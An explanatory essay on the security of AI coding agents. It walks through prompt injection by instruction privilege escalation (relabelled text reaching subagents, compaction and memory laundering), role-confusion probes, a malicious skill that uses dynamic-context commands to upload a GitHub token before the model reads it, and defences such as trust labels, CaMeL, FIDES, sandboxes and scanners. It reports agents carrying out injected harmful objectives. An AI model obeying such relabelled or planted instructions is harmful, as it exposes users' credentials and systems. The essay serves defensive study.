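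The subagent did what it was trained to do. The label was wrong, and nothing in the subagent's context window shows that the sentence came from a web page. Pinning doesn't help, because nobody has changed release-check. He et al. call this failure "instruction privilege escalation".

### Origin level and presented level

They define it by comparing two levels for a piece of text, $c$. The origin level, $P(c)$, is the level at which the text first enters the agent, and it never changes. The presented level, $P_{\text{har}}^{(k)}(c)$, is the one the harness gives the text after carrying it through $k$ new contexts. Both use the scale on which the researchers ranked skills and repository instruction files, with "system-effective" as the name of its top level:

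$$\text{tool} < \text{user} < \text{system-effective}$$

Escalation occurs when

$$P_{\text{har}}^{(k)}(c) > P(c)$$

The web page's advice has the origin level "tool". Copying it once into the subagent's brief gives it the presented level "user", so the condition holds. It would also hold for a harmless tip about npm, since the definition concerns labels and doesn't require damage.

The definition also misses some dangerous text, because the origin level depends on how a text arrives, not who wrote it. If the engineer installs release-check-pro by hand, its description first reaches the model in the system prompt. The description already has the highest origin level, so it doesn't escalate, even though a stranger wrote it. If the agent instead finds the skill in a repository, reads it and then installs it, the description starts as tool output and does escalate. To catch both cases, a harness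 would have to record the author as well as the origin level.

### Operations that relabel text

Several ordinary features of a harness copy text into a new context at a higher level.

| Operation | What the harness carries over | Level of the copy |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Delegation to a subagent | The task description | User |
| Stored goal | A goal, repeated until the agent completes it | User |
| Scheduled task | A prompt saved for later | User |
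| Installing a custom subagent | The subagent's standing instructions | Above the user |
| Installing a skill | The metadata, and the body on invocation | Above the user for metadata, user for the body |

He et al. tested the first four routes. They describe the skill route, which follows from where harnesses place skills, but didn't test it, so there is no success rate for it.

Relabelling can be avoided. Qwen Code shows the agent only a reminder that a stored goal exists, and the agent has to fetch the text with a tool call, so the goal comes back as tool output.

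Text can also lose its origin when a model rewrites it. In a long session, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary (compaction). The summary can turn "A web page said releases need no scan" into "releases need no scan". *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that compaction happens in every long session, even when the agent has no memory feature. A memory feature selects what to store, so developers can add a check at that step, whereas a summariser has to process the whole window.

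Stored memories have the same weakness. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that even when a claim is preserved word for word, later components can lose the ability to tell whether it was a web page's assertion or authorised policy. The resulting harm may be delayed. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports one test of a small Qwen model with an attack success rate of only 8.3% but a 99.0% rate of rewriting outside content into a more authoritative form. A benchmark that counted only immediate harm would have rated that agent fairly safe.

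### Ordinary text against relabelled text

To measure the effect of relabelling, He and colleagues gave the attacks 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing a key, deleting a database and opening the machine to remote commands. Every attack began in repository files that the agent read while setting up a harmless to-do application. The harmful code was not hidden, so a model that inspected it could recognise what it did. The researchers allowed up to ten attempts.

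The baselines were three known kinds of prompt injection whose text stayed at the tool level. The table shows the best result of the three next to the results for text that reached a subagent as a user message. In these runs, the harness carried out tool calls without review.

| Harness and model | Ordinary text, within ten attempts | Relabelled text, within ten attempts | Relabelled text, per attempt |
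| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

Claude Code withstood about two attempts in three, which matters if an attacker gets only one try. The third column does not show this difference, so the harnesses look equally weak there. The per-attempt rates come from few trials, between 13 for Codex and about 41 for Claude Code. All of Claude Code's resistance came before the relabelling. Once the text had reached a subagent as a user message, the attack succeeded every time in Claude Code and at least 96% of the time in the other harnesses.

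The message type may not explain the whole difference. A subagent starts with an empty context, so it also lacks whatever made the first agent suspicious. In one case, Codex's main agent read a server's code, saw that it would accept commands from outside, and refused to start it. A subagent that received only the request started the server without reading the code. He and colleagues attribute the change to the message type, but the subagent also knew less. Giving a fresh subagent the same request, but as tool output, would separate the two effects.

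Custom subagents put the attacker's text at the highest level. When their standing instructions spelled out the harmful change, the attack achieved none of the 13 objectives in Claude Code, between 7 and 11 in four other harnesses, and all 13 in OpenCode. When the harmful part was in a separate script, the attack achieved all 13 in every harness. Opus 4.8 can evidently refuse a high-ranking instruction, but only when the harm is visible. Attacks through stored goals and scheduled tasks also achieved all 13 objectives in each of the four setups the researchers tried.

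In three of the harnesses, a second model can approve or block each action. Relabelled text still achieved every objective in those harnesses because the reviewing model could mistake it for the user's own authorisation.

### Role confusion

A model can also misjudge the source of text that the harness has labelled correctly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking mainly by how the text is written.

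Their evidence comes from role probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role the model assigns to each token. The researchers trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four open models, the probes still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the messages were user text and at most a 20% probability that they were tool output.

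This misperception also predicted behaviour. The researchers tried 1,000 times to make an agent upload a private file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The agent complied 2% of the time when the probe registered the command least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered the command most strongly as user text.

Trusted text can lose rank in a similar way. The further a passage was from the start of a long system prompt, the less the probe registered it as system text, and adding more system markers made no difference. A company rule that follows a long list of skill descriptions might therefore carry less weight than its label suggests.

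Ye and colleagues ran their probes only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Newer commercial models seem to resist the published forgeries. In He and colleagues' tests, two methods that rely on role confusion achieved 4 and 3 of the 13 objectives in Gemini CLI, and none in the other five harnesses. Ye and colleagues would attribute such resistance to models memorising known attacks, which wouldn't protect them against new ones. He and colleagues reused known methods, so their results can't show whether this explanation is correct.

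Better training or clearer markers could reduce role confusion by helping the model use the correct label, which is still in the context window. Escalation needs a different remedy because that label is no longer there for the model to use.

### The minimum-trust rule

To prevent escalation, the harness has to carry provenance through every copy. It gives each text a trust level, and a text that a model derives from several sources gets the lowest level among them:

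$$\text{trust}(y) = \min\{\text{trust}(x_1), \ldots, \text{trust}(x_n)\}$$

Here $y$ is the new text, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are all the texts in the model's context window when it wrote $y$. They all count because nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced $y$. The harness must never present $y$ at a trust level above $\text{trust}(y)$.

Suppose the engineer asks the agent to draft a new skill for publishing packages. The agent reads the company's release-check and a web page on npm, then writes a SKILL.md file.

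| Text in the context window | Trust |
| :- | -: |
| The company's release-check | 3 |
| The engineer's request | 2 |
| The web page | 1 |
| The new SKILL.md | min(3, 2, 1) = 1 |

Under the rule, the harness must not install this file as a normal skill, because its description and body would then both rank above the web page. The agent can keep the file as a draft and consult it as information. A subagent's later summary of the draft also gets a 1, as does any copy of that summary made by other agents. Without the web page, the result would have been min(3, 2) = 2, and the skill could have loaded with the engineer's authority but not the company's.

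Only a trusted party should be able to raise a text's trust level. In *Utility Under Attack*'s (2026) design, anyone who stores a text can give it less trust than they have, but never more, so the engineer could review the draft and raise it to 2, but only the security team could raise it to 3. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires either several independent trusted parties or a fresh authorisation from the user for the particular action. Repetition doesn't raise trust, so ten web pages with the same advice would still have a trust level of 1.

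The rule goes back to a data integrity model that Kenneth Biba set out at the MITRE Corporation in the 1970s. His model controlled what could corrupt trusted data, while security models of the time mostly controlled who could read secrets. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data less trusted than itself or write to data more trusted than itself. An agent under that policy couldn't open a web page. Biba also described a low-water-mark policy, under which a program may read less trusted data but drops to that data's trust level. The minimum-trust rule applies this second policy to a context window. After reading the npm page, the agent can still write a draft, but it can no longer write to the company's skills folder.

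Trust levels are of little use unless each copy of a text keeps the level of its original source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested an attacker whose text passed through a tool that the agent trusted. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the text took on the tool's trust level, and never when it kept the level of its original source. The study describes tracking the original source as the hard part of the defence, and didn't build it.

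The harness also has to record the text's source before a model rewrites it, because a filter that runs on the finished summary can't check where the text came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* found that written notes about provenance alone couldn't stop harmful actions. A check before each action did stop them, but without reliable provenance it also blocked actions that the user had confirmed.

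### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 build such tracking into the agent. Both use information-flow control, a computer security technique that labels data and restricts where it may go.

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the first turns the user's trusted request into a plan, written as a small program in restricted Python. The second reads untrusted text and has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy and allows or denies the call. A hostile web page could corrupt a value in the plan, such as a version number, but it couldn't remove the scan, because the scan is already in the plan.

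The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of the attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss in task completion for CaMeL and similar designs at up to 30%, and point out that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the agent discovers during the task.

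*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and applies the minimum-trust rule to anything derived from it. It stores untrusted text in variables, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading. If the main model needs information about the text, it can query an isolated model and restrict the answer to, say, yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an injected instruction. The main model can also read the text in full, but its context then becomes untrusted and the harness blocks consequential tool calls.

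With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts leave out cases that AgentDojo misjudged, such as actions the checks had in fact blocked. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, so the labels suited the test unusually well. A company would have to choose which sources to distrust without knowing the attacks.

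The protection came at a high price in completed tasks.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that also has the checks on, but its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. A stronger model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, because o1 handled the variables better.

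In many of the banking failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so FIDES blocked the payment, as its designers intended. A skill is also a file of instructions, so under these rules an agent could use release-check for a release only if someone had already labelled the skill as trusted.

### Keeping the agent useful

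Under the minimum-trust rule, a context loses trust easily and doesn't regain it by itself. After a few hours of reading web pages and command output, an agent's context may be so untrusted that the agent can't do anything important. Security researchers call this label creep.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far a better arrangement of agents could limit the spread of labels. They used no language models, only random tasks of up to 20 tool calls divided among several agents. Their labels marked sensitive data rather than untrusted data, but the two kinds spread in much the same way. Using more agents, letting them communicate directly, and confining the sensitive tools to a few of them all helped. In one test, sending everything through a central coordinator affected about five percentage points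 more of the tool calls than the ideal arrangement did. Even the ideal arrangement couldn't stop the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to relax them.

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, lets the user decide which text to trust. The agent has access to the labels and policies, and can ask the user to endorse a text before reading it. If an email lists ten errands, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals, but it also covers any line the user overlooked. Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without any human help, and cut the number of interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. The evaluation contained no attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request, so it doesn't show how often people would endorse a harmful text.

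Another 2026 system, ELBA, lets a subagent use tools freely until it reads untrusted data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and both systems resisted all 105 attacks even with their policies switched off. Those tasks therefore can't show how much protection the policies add.

Some systems try to identify which inputs influenced an output, so that a page the model read but didn't use doesn't lower the output's trust level. One method runs the model several times, with and without a given input, and compares the answers. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the added running time as a serious limitation for agents that have to respond quickly.

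Some of the loss occurs because a trust level records where a text came from, not whether it is true. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, the cap that blocked poisoned memories also held back correct information from low-ranked sources. When a true correction came through such a source, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. A web page that warns of a real fault in the company's scanner would get the same low trust level as the page that says to skip the scan.

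*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation, or changes from an authenticated maintainer, could justify a less restrictive label. Release-check could qualify because the security team can sign the exact files it approved. The skill the agent drafted from the npm page would keep that page's label until someone authorized to relax the label had read the skill.

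## Which rules must be enforced outside the model?

A trust label, a ranking or a warning protects release-check only if the model reads a harmful instruction before it takes effect. But Claude Code's harness runs any shell commands marked in SKILL.md before the model sees the text. This feature, called dynamic context, normally saves time. In an example from Anthropic, a skill for summarising uncommitted code changes runs a command that lists them, so Claude receives the instructions and the changes together.

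### Commands that run before the model reads the skill

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) shows how an attacker can use this. The researchers started with Clawsights, a public skill that offers users a place on a leaderboard of Claude Code activity. It instructs the agent to fetch the user's GitHub token, which may open private repositories, and upload it with a usage report. A leaderboard has some reason to check who is uploading, but a token can give far more access than that requires, and Datadog judged the skill malicious. For the tests, the researchers redirected the upload to a domain they controlled.

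Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, recognised the theft and refused to run the skill. The researchers then moved the same two actions into dynamic context commands, which changed the order of events:

1. The user invokes the skill.
2. Claude Code runs the marked commands, which fetch the token and upload it.
3. Claude Code replaces the commands in the skill's text with their output.
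4. Claude reads the finished text and decides whether to continue.

At the last step Claude said it wouldn't execute the skill, but the upload had already happened. An engineer who read that refusal would probably think the token was safe and not replace it.

The refusal was also fragile. When the researchers gave Opus 4.7 the version without dynamic context, it ran the skill and didn't identify the theft. They saw this consistently but don't say how many runs they made. They also caution readers against treating this behavior as a fixed property of the model.

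Anthropic has since restricted dynamic context for skills that Claude Code downloads from a user's claude.ai account. In an ordinary session on the user's machine, the commands in these skills now reach Claude as text and don't run. In desktop sessions of Anthropic's Cowork, the harness removes such commands from every skill the user supplies. In cloud sessions they still run, but inside an isolated container. The change doesn't cover skills stored in a repository or a personal folder, so a cloned project's commands can still run before Claude reads them.

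An organisation can turn the feature off for users' own skills and for those from projects, plugins and added folders. Turning it off gives the model a chance to refuse, but Opus 4.7 did not refuse in Datadog's tests. Reviewers have to check a repository's subfolders as well as its top level, because Claude Code also loads skills from subfolders when the agent works there.

Hooks, which are commands that a harness runs automatically during a session, create a similar problem. A skill's metadata can declare hooks. According to Anthropic, Claude Code registers them when someone invokes the skill and keeps them active until the session ends.

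### Two ways to combine permissions

The metadata in Datadog's altered skill also pre-approved every shell command. It did this through the allowed-tools field, which lets the listed tools run without a prompt until the user sends another message. According to earlier documentation, a project skill's use of the field depended on the workspace trust dialog. By November 2026, Anthropic had stated that trust doesn't control the field, and that Claude Code applies it even in an unattended run in a folder the user has never trusted.

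Red Hat's March 2026 security guidance recommends the same field for limiting an agent's tools. An administrator who follows that advice in Claude Code might list the shell to confine a skill to it. The skill would keep all its other tools and could now use the shell without user approval.

These readings correspond to two ways of combining permissions. Let $O$ be the set of actions the organisation permits, $U$ the actions the user has granted, and $S$ the actions the skill declares that it needs. In a harness where the skill's field adds permissions, the agent can take these actions without a prompt:

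$$P_{\text{add}} = O \cap (U \cup S)$$

The symbol $\cup$ combines two sets, and $\cap$ keeps only what they have in common. Claude Code works roughly like this when the organisation sets $O$ by denying certain actions. The remaining actions in $O$ are available, subject to the user's ordinary permission settings, and may trigger a permission prompt.

In a harness where the field can only narrow permissions, an action needs all three parties:

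$$P_{\text{narrow}} = O \cap U \cap S$$

This is a proposed design. Suppose an engineer asks the release-check-pro skill to publish version 2.4 and leave the changelog unchanged. The engineer has also let the agent read files from other projects. The company denies access to private keys and permits everything else. The skill's author has written a broad declaration.

| Action | Company permits | Engineer granted | Skill declares | Additive harness | Narrowing harness |
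| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Run the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs | Runs |
| Publish version 2.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the changelog | Yes | No | Yes | Runs | Blocked |
| Send the build log to an outside address | Yes | No | Yes | Runs | Blocked |
| Read files from other projects | Yes | Yes | No | Runs | Blocked |
| Read private keys | No | No | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |

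The additive harness allows five of the six actions without a prompt, and the narrowing harness allows two. The changelog stays unchanged under the narrowing harness even if the model follows the skill, but under the additive harness it stays unchanged only if the model follows the engineer's request.

If a hostile publisher declared every possible action, $P_{\text{narrow}}$ would equal $O \cap U$, which is no more than the engineer had already granted. An honest declaration adds protection because the agent can't use tools that the skill doesn't need, even if a web page misleads the agent while the skill is active.

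The drawback is that authors must declare their needs accurately. Most fields in a SKILL.md file are optional, and a skill that omitted this one could not use any tools. The harness could let such a skill read files and ask the user about everything else, but users would then see more prompts. Li and colleagues attribute the low uptake of ChatGPT Plugins, which did have binding declarations, partly to the programming ability these required and the difficulty of describing long procedures in that form.

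Claude Code already applies the narrowing principle to a skill's model field. A skill can name the model it should run on, but if the organisation doesn't allow that model, the session keeps its current one. Extending the principle to tools would be a larger change, since many existing skills may rely on the additive reading.

The two designs also fail differently when a skill's metadata contains a mistake. Claude Code ignores a misspelt field without reporting an error, and if it can't parse the metadata at all, it loads the skill with no fields set. An author can use the disallowed-tools field to remove tools while a skill is active, but a typing error in the field's name would leave those tools available. In a narrowing harness, a typing error in the declaration would give the skill too few permissions, and someone would soon notice.

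### Managed settings and deny rules

Restrictions that protect a company therefore belong in the harness's settings, not in the skill. In Claude Code, an organisation can enforce managed settings on its users. These settings can turn off dynamic context or stop skills from syncing with claude.ai accounts. An organisation can also make Claude Code apply only managed permission rules, and Anthropic directs companies to this option if they want to stop repository skills from using allowed-tools.

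Managed settings prevent a repository or an engineer from loosening the company's rules. They don't help if the company chose the wrong rules, and they apply only to the harness they were written for. An engineer who opens the same repository in another harness needs equivalent settings there.

A deny rule blocks a tool for every skill and every prompt, however persuasive. It applies even when a skill pre-approves something the company has forbidden, such as reading private keys. But it covers only what someone thought to list. In the example, the company had no rule about build logs, so the additive harness sent the log to an outside address.

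A company could instead permit a short list of actions and deny everything else. This suits an agent that only publishes packages, because its work changes little from one release to the next. A programmer's everyday agent needs a much longer list, and if the list is too short, people will ask for exceptions until it no longer restricts much.

### Sandboxes, secrets and confirmation

A sandbox limits which files a program can reach and which addresses it can contact. These limits apply even if the model hasn't read the program, so they cover the bundled scripts that models tend to run without reading. If a sandbox lets an agent contact only npm, a script can't send the build log anywhere else. Whether a skill is sandboxed depends on the installation. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code,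 where file and network isolation are optional.

A sandbox can't prevent misuse of the actions it permits. If npm is an allowed destination, the sandbox can't distinguish a package that contains a password from one that doesn't. Schmotz and colleagues found that limiting network traffic also doesn't stop a link that carries a password in its address. A skill may be able to write to the project's AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which would change how the agent behaves in later sessions that don't use the skill. The sandbox also restricts only what runs inside it, so a company has to check that it covers dynamic context commands, hooks and the harness's own editing tools.

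Choosing the right limits is hard because a skill doesn't have to state what it needs. Li and colleagues argue that this leaves users and auditing tools unable to tell whether a sandbox is adequate. A sandbox that is too loose permits theft, while one that is too tight makes the skill fail, and the engineer may then turn the sandbox off to finish the job.

Withholding secrets from an agent protects them from theft even when every other check fails. Clawsights could take a GitHub token because the engineer's command-line tool was already signed in. An agent session without access to that token could not have uploaded it, whichever version of the skill it ran. If a task needs a token, the company can issue one that works for a single repository and soon expires. Red Hat advises against putting credentials in skills or storing them as plain text, and recommends OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting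 limited access, when no person is present to sign in.

This control doesn't protect files that the agent is supposed to read, such as unreleased code, or prevent misuse of a secret that the task requires. For example, an agent that holds a valid npm token can publish version 2.4 without a scan.

Confirmation means a person approves a particular action before the harness carries it out. It is worth the interruption for actions that nobody can reliably undo, such as publishing a package, deleting a database or making a payment. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the person can stop the action, provided they recognise the mistake.

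The confirmation prompt has to show what will actually happen. The agent in Schmotz and colleagues' demonstration described the theft as a backup, so a harness should build the prompt from the tool call, including the destination and the files, not from the model's description. For a release, it could show the package's contents and the scan result. Confirmation still fails if the person approves without reading, and an unattended agent has nobody to ask. For overnight work, the safe default is to stop before the irreversible step and leave it for someone to approve in the morning.

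### What a clean scan means

Scanners examine a skill before installation and try to identify malicious ones. Three systems from 2026 approach this differently.

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses 530 search patterns to find suspicious passages, such as a reference to a file of cloud credentials. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judges those passages along with some surrounding text. If no pattern matches, the skill passes without being checked by the model. About two thirds of the skills in the test passed this way, which saved model calls, but they included 15 of the 150 malicious skills. When SkillGate checks an installation, it reads the package's Markdown files, which wouldn't include a separate script such as scan-secrets.sh.

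SKILLLITE, by Ou and colleagues, starts with fixed checks that collect sensitive behaviour from the whole package. A small language model then infers the skill's purpose from SKILL.md and checks whether the behaviour fits that purpose. The model can run on a company's own machines, so private skills don't have to go to an outside provider.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*From Instructions to Exploits*, 2026) translate a skill's prose into program-like steps and connect them to the code in its scripts. Their scanner, SCS, can then trace a file from a slide-editing instruction to a backup script that uploads it. SCS flagged a presentation skill of this kind with all five language models they tried, while two scanners based on fixed rules missed the connection and passed the skill.

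| Scanner | Malicious and harmless skills in the test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| SkillGate | 150 written by hand, 1,500 from public repositories | 76.9% | 1.13% |
| SKILLLITE | 3,944 and 4,000 from MalSkillBench | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| SKILLLITE | 2,863 and 1,643 from SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| SKILLLITE | 157 and 299 from public registries | 73.7% | 4.8% |
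| SCS, average of five models | 117 and 117, checked by hand | 95.2% | About 24% |

The last percentage follows from SCS's average accuracy of 85.6% on equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills. The scanners were tested differently, so the table doesn't rank them.

The three SKILLLITE rows show how much the choice of test matters. SKILLLITE did best on a benchmark from which Ou and colleagues had removed 1,014 skills labelled merely suspicious, which were probably the hardest to classify. Its detection rate was lowest on the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had found in registries. It missed 26.3% of those, mostly because their sensitive behaviour seemed to fit their stated purpose.

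Other scanners showed much larger drops. Nvidia's SkillSpector, using only fixed rules, caught 86.7% of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench but 15.9% of those from registries. That version uses no language model, so a weak model can't explain the drop. The rules evidently matched the benchmark's attacks better than they matched the attacks people had published.

The false alarm rate also depends on the data. SCS flagged about a quarter of the harmless skills in its benchmark. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on 66,157 ClawHub skills, it flagged 2,473, or 3.7%. They tested the flagged skills in operation, reviewed them by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious. A company that used SCS on a public registry would need someone to investigate its warnings, because about three quarters of the flagged ClawHub skills were not confirmed as malicious.

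A rough calculation shows that a clean scan makes a skill less likely to be malicious but doesn't rule it out. Suppose 1.9% of skills are malicious, the share that Snyk confirmed in its audit, and SkillGate performs as well as it did in its own test. Of 10,000 skills, 190 would be malicious. SkillGate would catch 146 of them, miss 44, and flag about 111 harmless skills. About 0.45% of the skills that passed would be malicious, down from 1.9%. The scan is worth running because it removes roughly three quarters of the risk, but a company with hundreds of installed skills could still expect to have a malicious one.

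Even this estimate applies only if attackers don't adapt. Yang and colleagues state that their test covers only attackers who don't know about SkillGate, but its patterns are public. An attacker who can run a public scanner can revise a skill until it passes.

A scanner also can't check instructions that don't exist yet. AIR's Stitch skill passed several scanners because its link still led to genuine documentation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that SCS may miss resources and values that a skill obtains only at run time. SkillGate can check what MCP servers return during a session, but not pages the agent fetches with a shell command, and its published test covers only skill files.

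If release-check-pro's only fault were that it omits the scan for secrets, a scanner that searches for harmful behaviour would also find nothing to flag.

### Advice and evidence

Much of the published advice applies ordinary software security to skills. Red Hat recommends restricting who can edit skill files, reviewing updates, isolating scripts and giving an agent no more permissions than its user. Datadog, which sells security monitoring, also advises companies to require review of changes to a project's Claude Code folder and to record what agents run. These records help a company decide which credentials to replace after an attack, but they may not stop one.

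The tests behind these recommendations vary a good deal:

| Recommendation | Evidence |
| :- | :- |
| Turn off dynamic context | Datadog demonstrated the weakness but reports no run with the setting on |
| Restrict outgoing traffic | Blocked an upload in Schmotz and colleagues' demonstration, but not a leak through a link |
| Filter text before the model reads it | Cut attack success from 36.0% to 12.9% or less in Fujinuma and colleagues' main test |
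| Scan skills before installation | Several benchmarks, with lower detection on skills from real registries |
| Require signatures | Red Hat gives no test, and in March 2026 it knew of no widely known effort to sign skills |
| Fit permissions to each task | Red Hat describes this as an area for further exploration |

The advice to withhold tokens from an agent is untested but sound, because an agent can't upload a token it doesn't have. Experiments could measure how often this restriction prevents legitimate work and whether engineers then bypass it. FIDES left half of its test tasks unfinished, which suggests that restrictions can prevent a lot of legitimate work.

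### Making the scan a condition of publishing

Permissions can forbid an action, but they can't make the agent perform one. In the narrowing harness, release-check-pro can still publish version 2.4 without a scan. If the scan must always run, the company has to make publication depend on it.

One way is to take the npm token off engineers' machines and keep it on a release server. The agent submits a package, and the server runs the tests and its own copy of scan-secrets.sh. If both succeed, the server publishes exactly the files it checked. The server runs these checks regardless of which release-check the harness loaded, whether the model chose release-check-pro, or what a web page said about skipping the scan. The company's skill still helps the agent find problems before submitting the package.

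The company then has to protect the server and decide who can override a faulty scan. The agent must not be able to change the scanning script or get another token that can publish the package. The scan may still miss a password, even when the server runs it.

A server can enforce only some of release-check's steps. It can verify that the tests passed and that the scan found nothing. For a major version, it can't tell whether the agent understood the release policy, so the company would need a person to approve the release. The company can leave the wording of the changelog to the model, since a poor sentence there is easy to correct.
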